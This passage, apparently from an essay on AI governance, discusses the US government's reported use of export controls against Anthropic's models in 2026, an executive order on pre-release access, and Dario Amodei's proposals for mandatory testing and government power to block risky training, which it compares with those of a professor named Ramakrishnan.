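Some of the strongest action on AI in 2026 had no visible academic source. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on July 1. An executive order that month had called for a voluntary arrangement under which the government could see top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement. Officials could use powers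 written for other purposes to keep a model off the market, so they needed no new theory of liability.

Companies have also proposed laws for themselves. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the leading laboratories. He also wanted the government to have the power to block risky training, and he wanted developers to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Ramakrishnan also wants outsiders to check safety work before any harm occurs, but inspection is already common in banking and aviation, and there is too little evidence to show that either man influenced the other.

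A company's proposal can have an advantage over a professor's because legislators know that at least one regulated firm would accept it. SB 53 made large developers publish safety frameworks about two years after Anthropic began publishing its own. Amodei's call for the government to have the power to block training goes well beyond what the companies already do, and other developers have more reason to resist it.
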